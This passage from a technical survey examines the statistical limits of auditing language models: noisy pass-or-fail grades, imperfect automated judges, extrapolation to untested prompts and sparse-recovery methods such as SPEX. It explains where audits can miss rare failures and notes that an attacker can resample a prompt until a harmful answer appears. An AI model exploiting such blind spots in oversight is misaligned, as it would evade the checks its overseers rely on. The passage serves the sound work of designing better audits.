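Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024) came closer to what an audit needs in *RevMUX*, which merges inputs inside language models while leaving the main model's weights fixed. A fixed model struggles to tell merged inputs apart, so they trained small added modules to combine the inputs and separate the outputs. This requires white-box access, and they tested it on classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. Modules trained on ordinary inputs might also fail to reproduce the rare behaviour an auditor is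 looking for.

Pooling the grading is easier, since a grader can read many separately produced answers at once. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 language models on counting or adding up results over many items, using only items that every model handled correctly one at a time. Accuracy fell slightly with 20 to 100 items and clearly above 200, and at 2,000 every model was right less than 20% of the time. Noticing one bad answer is easier than getting an exact total, so these figures may be too pessimistic for an audit. But pooled grading doesn't reduce the number of prompts the audited model has to answer.

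An auditor with white-box access may be able to estimate an average over all inputs without running any of them. Such an average is a true mixed measurement. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple networks with random weights by tracking how the distribution of internal activity changes from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers, its best methods had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation. So far, the method has good guarantees only for random networks and for inputs with a simple mathematical distribution, and trained language models meet neither condition.

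### Noise in a pass-or-fail grade

Premise 4 is less demanding than it may appear. Although a language model is highly non-linear, its behaviour function at any prompt is, by the definition of a basis, a weighted sum of the building blocks' values at that prompt. The equation y = Ax + z therefore holds whatever happens inside the model, but the size of z is still a difficulty.

If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, a single try returns 0 or 1 rather than 0.05, with a typical error of 22 percentage points. With C₁ = 6, the previous section's bound limits the root-mean-square error of the reconstruction to six times that, or 131 points. This limit is uninformative because an estimated probability can't be off by more than 100 points.

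The bound is weak because it covers the worst case, in which the errors combine to mislead the auditor as much as possible. Independent random errors partly cancel. An auditor who already knew which ten weights mattered could fit them by least squares, with a typical error of σ√(k/m), where σ is the error of one reading. Reducing that error to 2 percentage points would take about 1,200 probes. Not knowing which ten out of a million matter can multiply that number by about ln n, to roughly 16,000. The "few hundred" probes in the million-prompt example are enough only when each reading is nearly exact.

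Some noise belongs to the behaviour function itself. Besides a few broad patterns, a model may have a small quirk at every prompt, caused by an odd word choice or a name. Gregg cites a result that taking m compressed measurements of n entries multiplies the variance of this kind of noise by n/m, compared with measuring every entry. For 1,000 probes of a million prompts, that is a factor of 1,000. Goodman and Potter point out that duplicate measurements don't help against noise that is already in the signal. Repeating a prompt in an audit averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the quirk, which stays the same.

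For mapping behaviour, it is therefore better to try many prompts once each than a few prompts repeatedly. If quirks have variance s² and the auditor tries each prompt r times, the least-squares fit from m total tries has variance k(σ² + rs²)/m, which is lowest at r = 1.

The auditor's building blocks may also be slightly wrong. Goodman and Potter note that compressed sensing uses a fixed grid of possible values, while real quantities such as a target's distance are continuous. They write that this mismatch "destroys sparsity". A tone halfway between two pitches on the grid has weights of about 0.64, 0.64, 0.21, 0.21, 0.13, 0.13 and so on. These shrink roughly as slowly as the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, for which the error bound was no better than guessing zero. An audit would have the same problem if its building blocks recorded only whether a prompt is framed as fiction, while the model responded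 to how convincing the fiction is.

### Errors by the grader

Graders make mistakes too, and many are language models. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares an automated safety judge with human experts on 270 responses. The judge and the experts agreed on 234, and in the rest the judge missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms. The judge's reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of the responses were violations, so it missed about 13% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless responses.

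If the true failure rate is θ, the reported rate is

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

where q₁ is the share of failures the grader catches and q₀ is the share of acceptable answers it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses this relationship to work back from the reported rate to the true one. With q₁ and q₀ both at 87%, a model that fails 1% of the time would get a reported failure rate of about 14%, nearly all of it false alarms. The correction is exact if the auditor knows both rates exactly. Here, the false-alarm rate comes from only about 75 harmless responses and has a standard error of 4 points, which is far too large for estimating a failure rate of 1%.

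The same formula changes the threshold for passing an audit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the reported one. With this judge, a 5% limit would become a 17% limit.

Grader errors don't interfere with sparse recovery if their rates are the same for every prompt. The graded function is then a shifted and shrunken copy of the true one, so its weights are non-zero in the same places, apart from the constant term. But a grader that makes more mistakes on some kinds of prompt adds patterns that the true function doesn't have. If it regularly overlooks subtle harm in medical answers, the reconstruction will show medical prompts as safe, and more probes will only bring the estimate closer to that wrong result.

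A grader that misses most failures also weakens the 3/m rule. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of problem in AI agents handling customer transactions. If such a judge had a 20% chance of catching each failure, a clean result on 1,000 probes would put an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%. The auditor can make that adjustment only after measuring the judge's detection rate with human labels, and without them a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

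### Yes-or-no readings

One-bit compressed sensing deals with readings that show only whether a weighted sum is positive or negative. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) gives a method that recovers a k-sparse signal from on the order of k log²(n/k) such readings. *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) reduces this to k log(n/k). That order holds even if each reading is flipped at random with a probability close to one half, although the constant factor grows.

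These methods recover the direction of the signal, meaning the relative sizes of its weights, but not its overall size, because doubling every weight leaves every sign unchanged. For example, if a grader marks an answer as a failure whenever its severity is above zero, two models whose severities differ by a factor of ten on every prompt get identical grades.

The theorems also rely on multipliers of varying size, drawn from a bell curve, which yes-or-no features don't provide. Suppose severity is a + 0.5b, where a is +1 for prompts framed as fiction and −1 for others, and b is +1 for prompts in English and −1 for others. The sign of the sum always equals a, so no number of probes would reveal that language affects severity.

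Randomness in the model's answers can make the effect of b visible. If the model fails more often when the severity is higher, the share of failures shows how far the weighted sum is from zero. Statisticians often describe such data with *logistic regression*, in which the weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds of failure. Plan and Vershynin show that on the order of k log(2n/k) yes-or-no trials are also enough to estimate the weights in logistic regression.

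Working with odds can also make the behaviour function sparser. Suppose the odds of failure start at 1 to 1,000 and each of three features multiplies them by ten. On a logarithmic scale, the function needs only four weights, one for the base level and one for each feature. On the probability scale, the features interact, so the function needs eight weights, one for each combination of features.

### Repeats for a small probability

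Sometimes an auditor needs to know how often a model fails on one particular prompt, such as a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent. If the model complies once in 1,000 tries on average, the auditor needs about 3,000 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once. Estimating the probability with a typical error of a fifth of its value takes about 25,000 repeats.

The typical error in estimating a probability p from N repeats is about √(p/N), which is larger than p itself when p is below 1/N. Wu and colleagues note that sampling is then less accurate than guessing zero. In their random networks, calculating the probability from the weights took about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples, and the relative error stayed below 30% even for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. An auditor of a deployed language model has to estimate the probability by repeating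 the prompt, and an attacker can repeat it too. If a prompt has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

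## How far from a tested prompt a prediction holds

The recovery theorems assume that the auditor draws probes at random from the whole set of prompts. But users write prompts that no tester thought of, and the auditor has to predict the model's behaviour on those prompts from tests of other prompts. The *extrapolation distance* is how far a point lies from the nearest measurements used to predict its value. Its effect on sparse recovery is easiest to see with sea waves, where distance has a natural unit.

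### Three wave recorders

In *Extrapolation of random wave field data via compressive sampling*, Malara, Kougioumtzoglou and Arena (2018) simulated three recorders spaced evenly around a circle and used compressed sensing to predict the water height at the circle's centre. Each recorder took 120 readings over 60 seconds, and the dominant waves were about 28 metres long.

The team built a lot of physics into the basis. Each element was a regular wave with its own frequency and direction, and in deep water the frequency determines the wavelength. The directions came from the same distribution that generated the simulated sea.

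When the recorders were 0.1 wavelengths (about 3 metres) from the centre, the predicted water height followed the true height well, although some predicted crests and troughs were slightly too high or too low. At 0.5 wavelengths the prediction was rough, and beyond about one wavelength it was uncorrelated with the true height.

Small errors in the reconstructed waves matter more farther from a recorder. Suppose the reconstruction matches a wave at one recorder but gets its direction wrong by 20 degrees. A tenth of a wavelength from that recorder, the predicted crests arrive at most 3.5% of a cycle too early or too late. At a full wavelength the error can reach 35% of a cycle, which is enough to predict a dip where there is a crest.

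Plain ℓ1 minimisation produced false peaks at high frequencies, even at 0.1 wavelengths. The team removed them by *reweighting* the basis before running the ℓ1 minimisation. They made a quick least-squares estimate for each of many simulated records of the same sea, gave more weight to the basis functions that came out strong, and repeated this until the weights settled. At 0.5 wavelengths, the reweighted method preserved the main features of the correlation between locations, which the plain method lost completely. A real sea provides only one record, so the team suggests cutting that record into pieces and treating each as a separate record.

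Real waves have sharp crests and flat troughs, which a simple sum of regular waves doesn't reproduce. To see how much this matters, the team repeated the test at 0.1 wavelengths with 100 simulations of each of three increasingly steep seas. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and true water height.

| Steepness | Simple (linear) waves | Realistic (nonlinear) waves |
|---|---|---|
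| 0.035 | 0.758 | 0.752 |
| 0.052 | 0.807 | 0.790 |
| 0.071 | 0.816 | 0.786 |

The nonlinear waves reduced the correlation by at most 0.03, so a basis that is slightly wrong can still be useful. But even a correlation of 0.8 leaves a typical error of about 60% of the water's typical displacement. This was also a favourable case, because the predicted point lies in the middle of the recorders. That makes the prediction geometrically an interpolation, although the team calls it extrapolation.

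### Beyond the edge of the measurements

Predicting outside the measured region is much harder. It is possible in theory for a *band-limited* signal, which contains no frequencies above some limit. Exact knowledge of such a signal over any interval, however short, determines it everywhere. But if the measurements are inexact, the prediction errors grow very quickly outside the interval.

Slepian functions, which form a basis for band-limited signals, show why. They are ordered by λ, the share of each function's energy (its total squared value) that falls inside the measured interval. λ is close to 1 for the first few functions and almost zero for later ones, which barely show in the measurements but are large outside the interval. If λ is one in a million, a component of ordinary size leaves a ripple only a thousandth as large inside the interval. Measurement noise can produce the same ripple,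 and fitting it as if it were signal predicts a large signal outside the interval that isn't there. In general, fitting a component can multiply the noise by up to 1/√λ.

*Practical band-limited extrapolation relying on Slepian series and compressive sampling* (Gosse, 2010) used these functions to extend several smooth signals 15% beyond the measured interval. With no added noise, the error for one fading oscillation was around 10^-14 inside the interval and grew to about 10^-3 outside it, a factor of 100 billion. Part of that error may have arisen because the signal was not exactly band-limited.

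On the same signal, compressed sensing had errors of about 10^-3 inside the interval and 10^-2 outside. Gosse calls it "less naturally an extrapolation method" because its theorems require random sample points, whereas here the unknown values are all at one end. In one test with 256 known and 39 unknown points, 82 points chosen at random would all be known ones only about once in a million draws.

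Compressed sensing did much better on a signal made of two tones that each completed a whole number of cycles over the known and unknown parts combined. That signal was sparse in the Fourier basis, and the error hardly changed at the edge of the measurements. Distance matters much less when the basis fits this well, but an auditor would need to know such a basis for prompts.

Some recovery guarantees cover measurements from only part of a domain, including one that Valdez, Yuffa and Wakin (2022) prove for antenna testing in *Restricted Domain Compressive Sensing for Antenna Metrology*. They keep the Slepian functions concentrated in the measured part and treat the others as noise, so the reconstruction is most accurate when the signal's energy lies mainly in that part. In an audit, this method would treat a behaviour that appears only on untested kinds of prompt as noise.

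*Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) calculates how fast the prediction error grows beyond the measured range for analytic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them near every point. The measurements are equally spaced between −1 and 1, and each has an error of at most ε. At a point x beyond 1, the prediction error is roughly ε^α for a function of size about 1. The exponent α falls from 1 at the edge of the measurements to 0 at a limit that depends on how smooth the function is. The table uses the limit for 1/(1 + x²), which is about 1.41, and leaves out constant factors that make the error larger.

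| x | α | Error if ε = 0.0001 | Error if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

At x = 1.3, making the prediction ten times as accurate requires measurements about ten million times as accurate. No other method can do substantially better, because some functions stay within ε of zero throughout the measured interval and still rise at this rate outside it.

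If an auditor knows only that each error is at most 0.01, adding points to a grid beyond about 110 does not improve the worst case. But independent random errors, such as those from randomness in a model's answers, average out slowly with more probes.

An auditor meets the same problem on any scale that extends past the tested range, such as conversation length or, when predicting from earlier models, model capability. If the auditor tests conversations of up to 20 turns, x = 1.3 corresponds to only 23 turns.

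### A wavelength for prompts

To apply the wave result, an auditor needs to know the distance over which a model's behaviour stays similar. There is no obvious way to measure distance between prompts. An auditor could count the characters or facts that differ, or compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a three-level scale. Level 1 keeps the same entities, events and actions in different words, level 2 can omit one of them, and level 3 can omit any number.

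Even changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning can have large effects on a model's accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, including one on older models in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats that varied only in details such as spacing, capitals and separators.

Typical effects are much smaller. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five models from 2024 on 120 tasks and found that changing a prompt's vocabulary or syntax produced a median gain of about 1%. But changing word forms improved summarisation by 23.6% in one model and worsened it by 16.4% in another.

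Larger models may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity falls as models within a series get larger, and that adding one worked example to the prompt reduces it substantially. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reported that in the older Llama 2 chat models, the spread of scores across prompts was slightly larger for the 70-billion-parameter version than for the 7-billion-parameter version.

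For behaviour closer to what a safety auditor measures, the result depends on whether one compares averages or single prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things they would deal with first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when both are out in the rain. Rewording 262 such prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in the models' overall priorities.

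*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether four models held their position or gave in when challenged, using 90 cases in three wordings each. Outcomes for individual cases agreed only moderately across wordings, even though broad rankings stayed stable. An average can stay the same while individual prompts switch in both directions. Some of the disagreement may be randomness, since a model that gives in half the time will often produce different outcomes when the same prompt is repeated.

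Other changes shift behaviour on many prompts at once. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models with different *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. Changing the system prompt had a modest effect on how well the models distinguished unsafe from safe requests and a much larger effect on their threshold for refusing. All 13 refused more readily when the instructions favoured refusal than when they favoured answering.

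The average thresholds correspond to refusing roughly 82% of unsafe requests in one case and 74% in the other, if the model distinguishes the requests equally well in both. An auditor therefore can't assume that results from one system prompt hold for another. But a single threshold describes much of the shift, so a modest number of extra probes might be enough to estimate it.

The grader can make a model look more sensitive than it is. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave the same judge model differently worded instructions with the same meaning. The judge consistently marked more answers as harmful when the instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts on six features of their wording, but none consistently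 improved agreement between different models' scores. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) adds that the scoring procedure can contribute to the variation.

With a fixed grader, an auditor could estimate a model's "wavelength" by testing many pairs of prompts at different distances and plotting the correlation between their outcomes against distance. One wavelength would probably not be enough, since changing a prompt's layout may have little effect on the outcome while changing its topic has a large one.

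### Smoothness and coverage

Unlike a correlation, which describes what usually happens, a smoothness constant gives a guarantee. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. If an auditor knew L for a behaviour function, then for every prompt within a distance h of a tested prompt, the function's value would be within Lh of the tested value.

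*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats a language model as a function and uses a Taylor expansion to approximate the change in its output as the slope times the change in the input. If the slope is steep, a small edit to the prompt can have a large effect on the output.

Good Lipschitz constants are known for parts of a model. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves a constant of 1/2 for softmax, the step that turns scores into weights that add up to one, and measured values as high as 0.4999 in practice. But bounds for successive layers multiply. If each of 60 layers could double a difference, the bound for the whole model would be about 10^18, which is too large to be useful for predicting its behaviour.

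*BOReFT* (2026), a method for finding texts that score highly on some measure, has an error bound that combines a Lipschitz constant with a coverage distance in embedding space. The paper calls the bound "loose by construction" because it uses the worst-case constant and ignores the direction of the difference between texts.

Even with a good constant, the auditor needs a tested prompt near every untested one. Suppose d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each prompt, and the auditor divides this space into cells of width h and tests one prompt in each. That takes (1/h)^d prompts. With d = 10 and h = 0.1, the total is ten billion, and halving h multiplies it by 1,024.

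Placing the probes more cleverly doesn't help much. In *Approximation of Functions*, Krieg and Ullrich (2026) consider the function that gives each point's distance to the nearest probe, where distance means the largest difference in any of the d numbers. This function and its negative both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and are zero at every probe, so the readings are the same for both. With a million probes in ten dimensions, at least half of the space is more than 0.11 from every probe. In 100 dimensions, at least half is more than 0.43 away, although a single probe at the centre would be within 0.5 of every point.

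The number of dimensions that matter may be much smaller than the length of an embedding. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) assumes this for prompts about diseases and derives a sample size that grows roughly in proportion to this smaller number. However, the number of probes an auditor needs still grows exponentially with it, because each probe tests only one prompt, while each of the paper's data samples can be scored against every candidate set of prompts.

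Mathematicians call this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*, and extra smoothness doesn't generally remove it. Krieg and Ullrich describe a 2009 theorem by Novak and Woźniakowski about functions whose values and partial derivatives of every order are at most 1 in size. Guessing zero everywhere guarantees an error of at most 1 for these functions, but guaranteeing an error below 1 at every point takes at least 2^(d/2) samples, with d/2 rounded down. This lower bound is 32 samples for d = 10 and about 10^15 for d = 100.

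The proof groups the variables into pairs, adds the two variables in each pair, and takes the product of every subset of these sums. This gives 2^(d/2) very smooth functions. If there are fewer probes than functions, some weighted combination of the functions is zero at every probe but reaches a size of 1 elsewhere. That combination belongs to the null space, so the auditor can't distinguish it from zero.

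Random sampling avoids the curse of dimensionality when estimating averages, but Krieg and Ullrich cite a proof that the curse remains for guarantees at every point, even with random, adaptive measurements. Compressibility can help when smoothness isn't enough. If the absolute values of a smooth function's Fourier weights add up to at most 1, the number of samples needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with d. However, the available method has to search through at least 2^d possible weights, which is impractical when d is large.

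Computation also limited a later adaptation of the wave method for predicting wind speeds. *Wind data extrapolation and stochastic field statistics estimation via compressive sampling* (2022) applies it along one spatial dimension, such as the height of a wind-turbine tower. In two dimensions, the method sometimes required too much computation, so the researchers switched to a different one based on low-rank matrices.

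### Functions that vary in only a few directions

A function of many variables can be easy to learn if it changes in only a few directions. The simplest example is a *ridge function*, f(x) = g(a·x), where a·x is a weighted sum of the d variables. A model's refusals would follow a ridge function if they depended only on a danger score that was a weighted sum of many features of the prompt.

Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral (2010), in *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions*, show how to learn such a function from point queries:

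1. Query f at several random base points.
2. From each base point, take small steps in random directions, moving every coordinate up or down by the same amount. The change in f divided by the step size gives the slope in that direction.
3. Each slope is a sum of the entries of a with random signs, multiplied by the steepness of g at the base point. If a is compressible, ℓ1 minimisation recovers its direction from these slopes.
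4. Query f along that direction to learn g.

The difference between two neighbouring probes depends on all the entries of a, so it works like the mixed measurements in the recovery theorems. With 20 base points and 200 directions, the first two steps take 4,020 queries. Under favourable conditions, the number of queries needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on d.

An auditor needs many tries to estimate a slope this way because the grades are noisy. With pass-or-fail grades and a failure rate of 5%, the difference between two single tries has a typical error of 0.31. Dividing by a step size of 0.1, which Fornasier and colleagues found practical, gives a slope with an error of 3.1. Reducing that error to 0.1 takes about 950 tries at each of the two prompts. The auditor also has to move a prompt slightly in an arbitrary direction in embedding space, where most points don't correspond to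 any text. An auditor with white-box access could feed such points into the model directly.

The method fails if g is flat where most points lie. On a sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, with a also of length 1, a·x typically has a magnitude of about 0.1. Fornasier and colleagues give an example in which g is zero up to 1/2 and then rises to 1. Only about one random point in 20 million has a·x above 1/2, so with almost any practical set of queries, the function would appear to be zero everywhere. A model that misbehaves only when many features of a prompt occur together could resemble this function.

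Behaviour may also not follow a ridge function. *Approximation of Generalized Ridge Functions in High Dimensions* (2017) gives the example of predicting fire risk from a network of sensors. Terrain and vegetation also affect the risk, so it is unlikely to depend only on one weighted sum of the readings.

In *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube*, Doerr and Mayer (2019) study variables that each range from −1 to 1, which is closer to a list of prompt features. If many features have small effects of unknown sign, a·x is large only near the corners where the features' signs match those of their weights, and d features give 2^d corners. They prove that the number of queries needed for a useful guarantee at every point grows at least like e^(d/8), even for methods that choose queries randomly and adaptively. Leaving out a constant factor, that is about 270,000 queries for d = 100 and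 10^54 for d = 1,000.

The curse of dimensionality disappears if a few weights are much larger than the rest and g is smooth enough. But the guaranteed error of Doerr and Mayer's method shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of queries until that number is exponential in d. In earlier work that also assumed the signs of the weights were known, the task was almost as easy as learning a function of one variable. An auditor who knows whether each feature makes failure more or less likely may therefore need far fewer queries.

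## Behaviour that depends on few parts of the prompt

Premise 2 of the argument for audits is that the behaviour function is sparse or compressible in a known basis. The most direct tests of this premise examine one prompt at a time. Researchers mask some of the prompt's words, record how the model's output changes, and look for a short list of weights that predicts the output under every possible mask. A 20-word prompt has more than a million masked versions, and a 1,000-word prompt has 2^1000.

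### A basis for masked prompts

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that scores the sentiment of "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" leaves "Her acting … fails to impress", and the score turns negative.

Let m be a list with a 1 for each word that stays in the prompt and a 0 for each masked word, and let f(m) be the model's output. The *Boolean Fourier transform* writes f as

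f(m) = Σ F(S) χ_S(m),

where the sum runs over all 2^n sets S of words, including the empty set. The building block χ_S(m) is +1 if the masked prompt keeps an even number of the words in S, and −1 if it keeps an odd number. The weight F(S) is the average of f(m)χ_S(m) over all masks. Every block has the same size at every mask, so coherence is as low as it can be.

Suppose a sentence scores +2 when it contains both "never" and "fails" or neither of them, and −2 when it contains only one. Neither word has any effect when averaged over the presence and absence of the other, and a single weight of 2 on the pair fully describes the score. A method that gives each word its own score can't represent this interaction. With the real classifier, such methods credited "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment.

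A prompt of 1,000 words has about 8 trillion combinations of five words, which is far too many to list for ordinary ℓ1 minimisation. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) chooses its masks so that it can work out which combinations matter without listing them all.

### How SPEX finds the weights

1. **Coded masks.** SPEX gives every word a random string of b bits and uses the strings to generate 2^b masks. For each mask it picks some of the b positions, and keeps a word if the word's string has an odd number of ones there. It does this C times with fresh strings.
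2. **Controlled aliasing.** Aliasing is the blending of different weights when there are too few samples to separate them. A Fourier transform of the 2^b outputs gives 2^b sums, or bins, and the random strings determine which bin each weight falls into. With b = 8 and 80 large weights, a given large weight has a bin to itself about 73% of the time.
3. **Decoding isolated weights.** SPEX repeats the masks with shifts. A shift switches a chosen set of words from kept to masked or the reverse, and it flips the sign of a weight if the set contains an odd number of that weight's words. The pattern of flips identifies the combination. With eight words numbered 0 to 7 in binary, three shifts are enough to identify a single word: if the first and third shifts flip the sign and the second doesn't, the word is number 101, or 5. For combinations of several words and noisy outputs, SPEX uses an error-correcting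 code from digital communications, which takes about t log₂ n shifts. The parameter t sets how many words and errors it can handle.
4. **Message passing.** After decoding a weight, SPEX subtracts it from its bin in each of the C groups. This can leave another weight alone in a bin, so the program tries again, and it stops when it can't decode anything more.

The total is about C · 2^b · t · log₂ n model calls. Kang and colleagues used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, so a prompt with 1,000 words takes 3 × 256 × 5 × 9.97, or about 38,000 calls. The codes come in fixed lengths, which raised the actual number to 43,008.

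By comparison, k ln(n/k) is about 2,000 for 80 weights among 8 trillion candidates, ignoring the constant factor. SPEX makes roughly 20 times as many calls, and in return its computation grows only slightly faster than linearly with prompt length. The design is wasteful for prompts of 14 words or fewer, because it makes more calls than there are possible masks.

### How much a few weights explain

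Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and on questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage (DROP). A small classifier, DistilBERT, scored the reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions. For each prompt, they compared the reconstruction with the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. The table shows R², the share of the output's variance that the reconstruction explains.

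| Task | Parts masked | SPEX | Best method with one score per part | Weights SPEX kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | 118 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP | 64–127 words | 0.51 | 0.30 | 56 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 79 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

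For the longest reviews, 82 weights out of more than 2^1000 explain 71% of the variance, which is good evidence of some sparsity. But an R² of 0.71 still means a typical error of 54% of the output's usual variation. For long DROP passages, the R² is 0.55 and the typical error is 67%. The unexplained part could be thousands of tiny weights or a few larger ones that SPEX failed to decode. Kang and colleagues say that the method can fail without sparsity. On HotpotQA with 32 to 63 sentences, a method that lists every pair reached an R² of 0.59, slightly better than SPEX.

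These figures also describe prompts with about half their words removed at random. For a 1,000-word prompt, almost every random mask keeps between 450 and 550 words. The original prompt differs greatly from nearly all of these masked versions, so a reconstruction could have a high R² and still be wrong about the original and about versions missing only a few words.

The readings were also better than most auditors would get, because they had almost no noise, unlike a pass-or-fail grade on one answer. For the reviews, they were *logits* (the scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities), and for the questions, they were based on the probability the model assigned to its original answer.

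SPEX can help explain a failure that an auditor has already found. Kang and colleagues rewrote the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the five people and pulling the lever might only strain the user, who hasn't stretched. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. One of the strongest influences towards the wrong answer was a combination of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The team suggests that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version. Llama 3.2 3B was right only 11.8% of the time, but SPEX traced its errors to other words. Deleting the sentence about stretching raised its accuracy to 20.8%, even though that sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever.

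### Fewer calls when small combinations point to large ones

In *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team looked for further structure that would reduce the number of calls. They took the strongest combinations for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images and removed one part at a time. More than 80% of the time, the smaller combination was also among the strongest.

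ProxySPEX uses this pattern. It queries the model on uniformly random masks and fits *gradient-boosted trees*, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. These trees are good at finding a large combination if its smaller parts already matter. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier weights exactly, without querying the model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 weights were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

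On reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth as many model calls, but was only around three to five times faster. Its trees did poorly on an artificial function built from ten random combinations of five parts, in which the smaller combinations within each five had no weight of their own. An auditor who uses ProxySPEX therefore assumes both sparsity and hierarchy, meaning that when a combination matters, smaller combinations within it tend to matter too.

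Other researchers have found sparsity when they break a model's output into AND and OR interactions. *AND interactions* add to the output only when every word in a set is present, and *OR interactions* add to it when at least one is. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* proves, building on earlier work, that a small number of these interactions can approximate a well-trained network's output on all masked versions of a prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions on 20 inputs for each of several combinations of language model and dataset, and found that a few were large and the vast majority were close to zero.

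### Learning functions of low degree

A function has *degree* d if all its non-zero Fourier weights belong to combinations of at most d features. The features can be words in one prompt or properties of prompts in general, such as whether a prompt is in English.

In 1991, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published an algorithm that uses chosen queries to find every weight above a threshold θ. It divides the combinations into those with and without the first feature and estimates the total squared weight in each group. It discards any group whose total is too small to contain a large weight, divides the remaining groups by the second feature, and so on. If f lies between −1 and 1, the squared weights add up to at most 1, so only about 1/θ² groups can remain after each round. For θ = 0.1, that is about 100 groups, however many combinations there are.

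Eskenazis and Ivanisvili proved that random queries can be enough (*Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, 2021). Their method estimates every weight of degree up to d by averaging, keeps those above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. This works because an inequality, first proved in its original form in the 1930s, implies that a bounded function of low degree can't have many sizeable weights. Low degree therefore implies a form of compressibility, as premise 2 requires. The proof requires only that the readings are bounded and correct on average, so it also covers pass-or-fail grades.

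For a fixed degree and accuracy, the number of queries grows in proportion to log n, whereas earlier results needed about n^d log n and then n^(d−1) log n. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the number of queries. But that number also contains a factor of 1/ε^(d+1), where ε is the mean squared error. A typical error of 0.1 means ε = 0.01, and for combinations of three features the factor is then 100 million. The constants are also large. For pairs of features at the same accuracy, the older type of bound is smaller until there are nearly 4,000 features.

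All of this concerns the average error. *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) studies how many queries are needed to keep the error small at every point. Its example is a reconstruction error spread evenly over n features. If the error's typical size is 0.02 and n is 1,000, it reaches 0.63 at the point where the features' contributions all have the same sign. Someone who uses the reconstruction to look for the worst prompt may be led to such a point.

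They proved that estimating a function with s non-zero weights from noisy queries requires on the order of ns²σ²/ε² queries, where ε is now the largest allowed error, σ is the noise in one reading and s is at most n. Choosing each query after seeing the earlier answers doesn't change this. With 1,000 features, 80 weights, pass-or-fail grades at a 5% failure rate and a largest allowed error of 10 percentage points, the formula gives about 30 million queries, ignoring constant factors. Without noise, the number required is only on the order of ns, or 80,000 in this example.

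### Covering combinations instead of estimating them

Software testers also face too many combinations of inputs. They make sure that every combination of a few settings occurs in at least one test, without reconstructing the program's behaviour. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) illustrate this with a choice of two operating systems, two processors and two internet protocols. These give eight configurations, but four well-chosen ones include every pair of settings. The table shows which protocol to test with each system and processor.

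| | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | IPv4 | IPv6 |
| Linux | IPv6 | IPv4 |

A *covering array* of strength t is a set of tests that includes every combination of values of any t parameters. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) point out that if each fault depends on at most t parameters, and each parameter has only a few values, testing all such combinations is effectively as good as testing everything.

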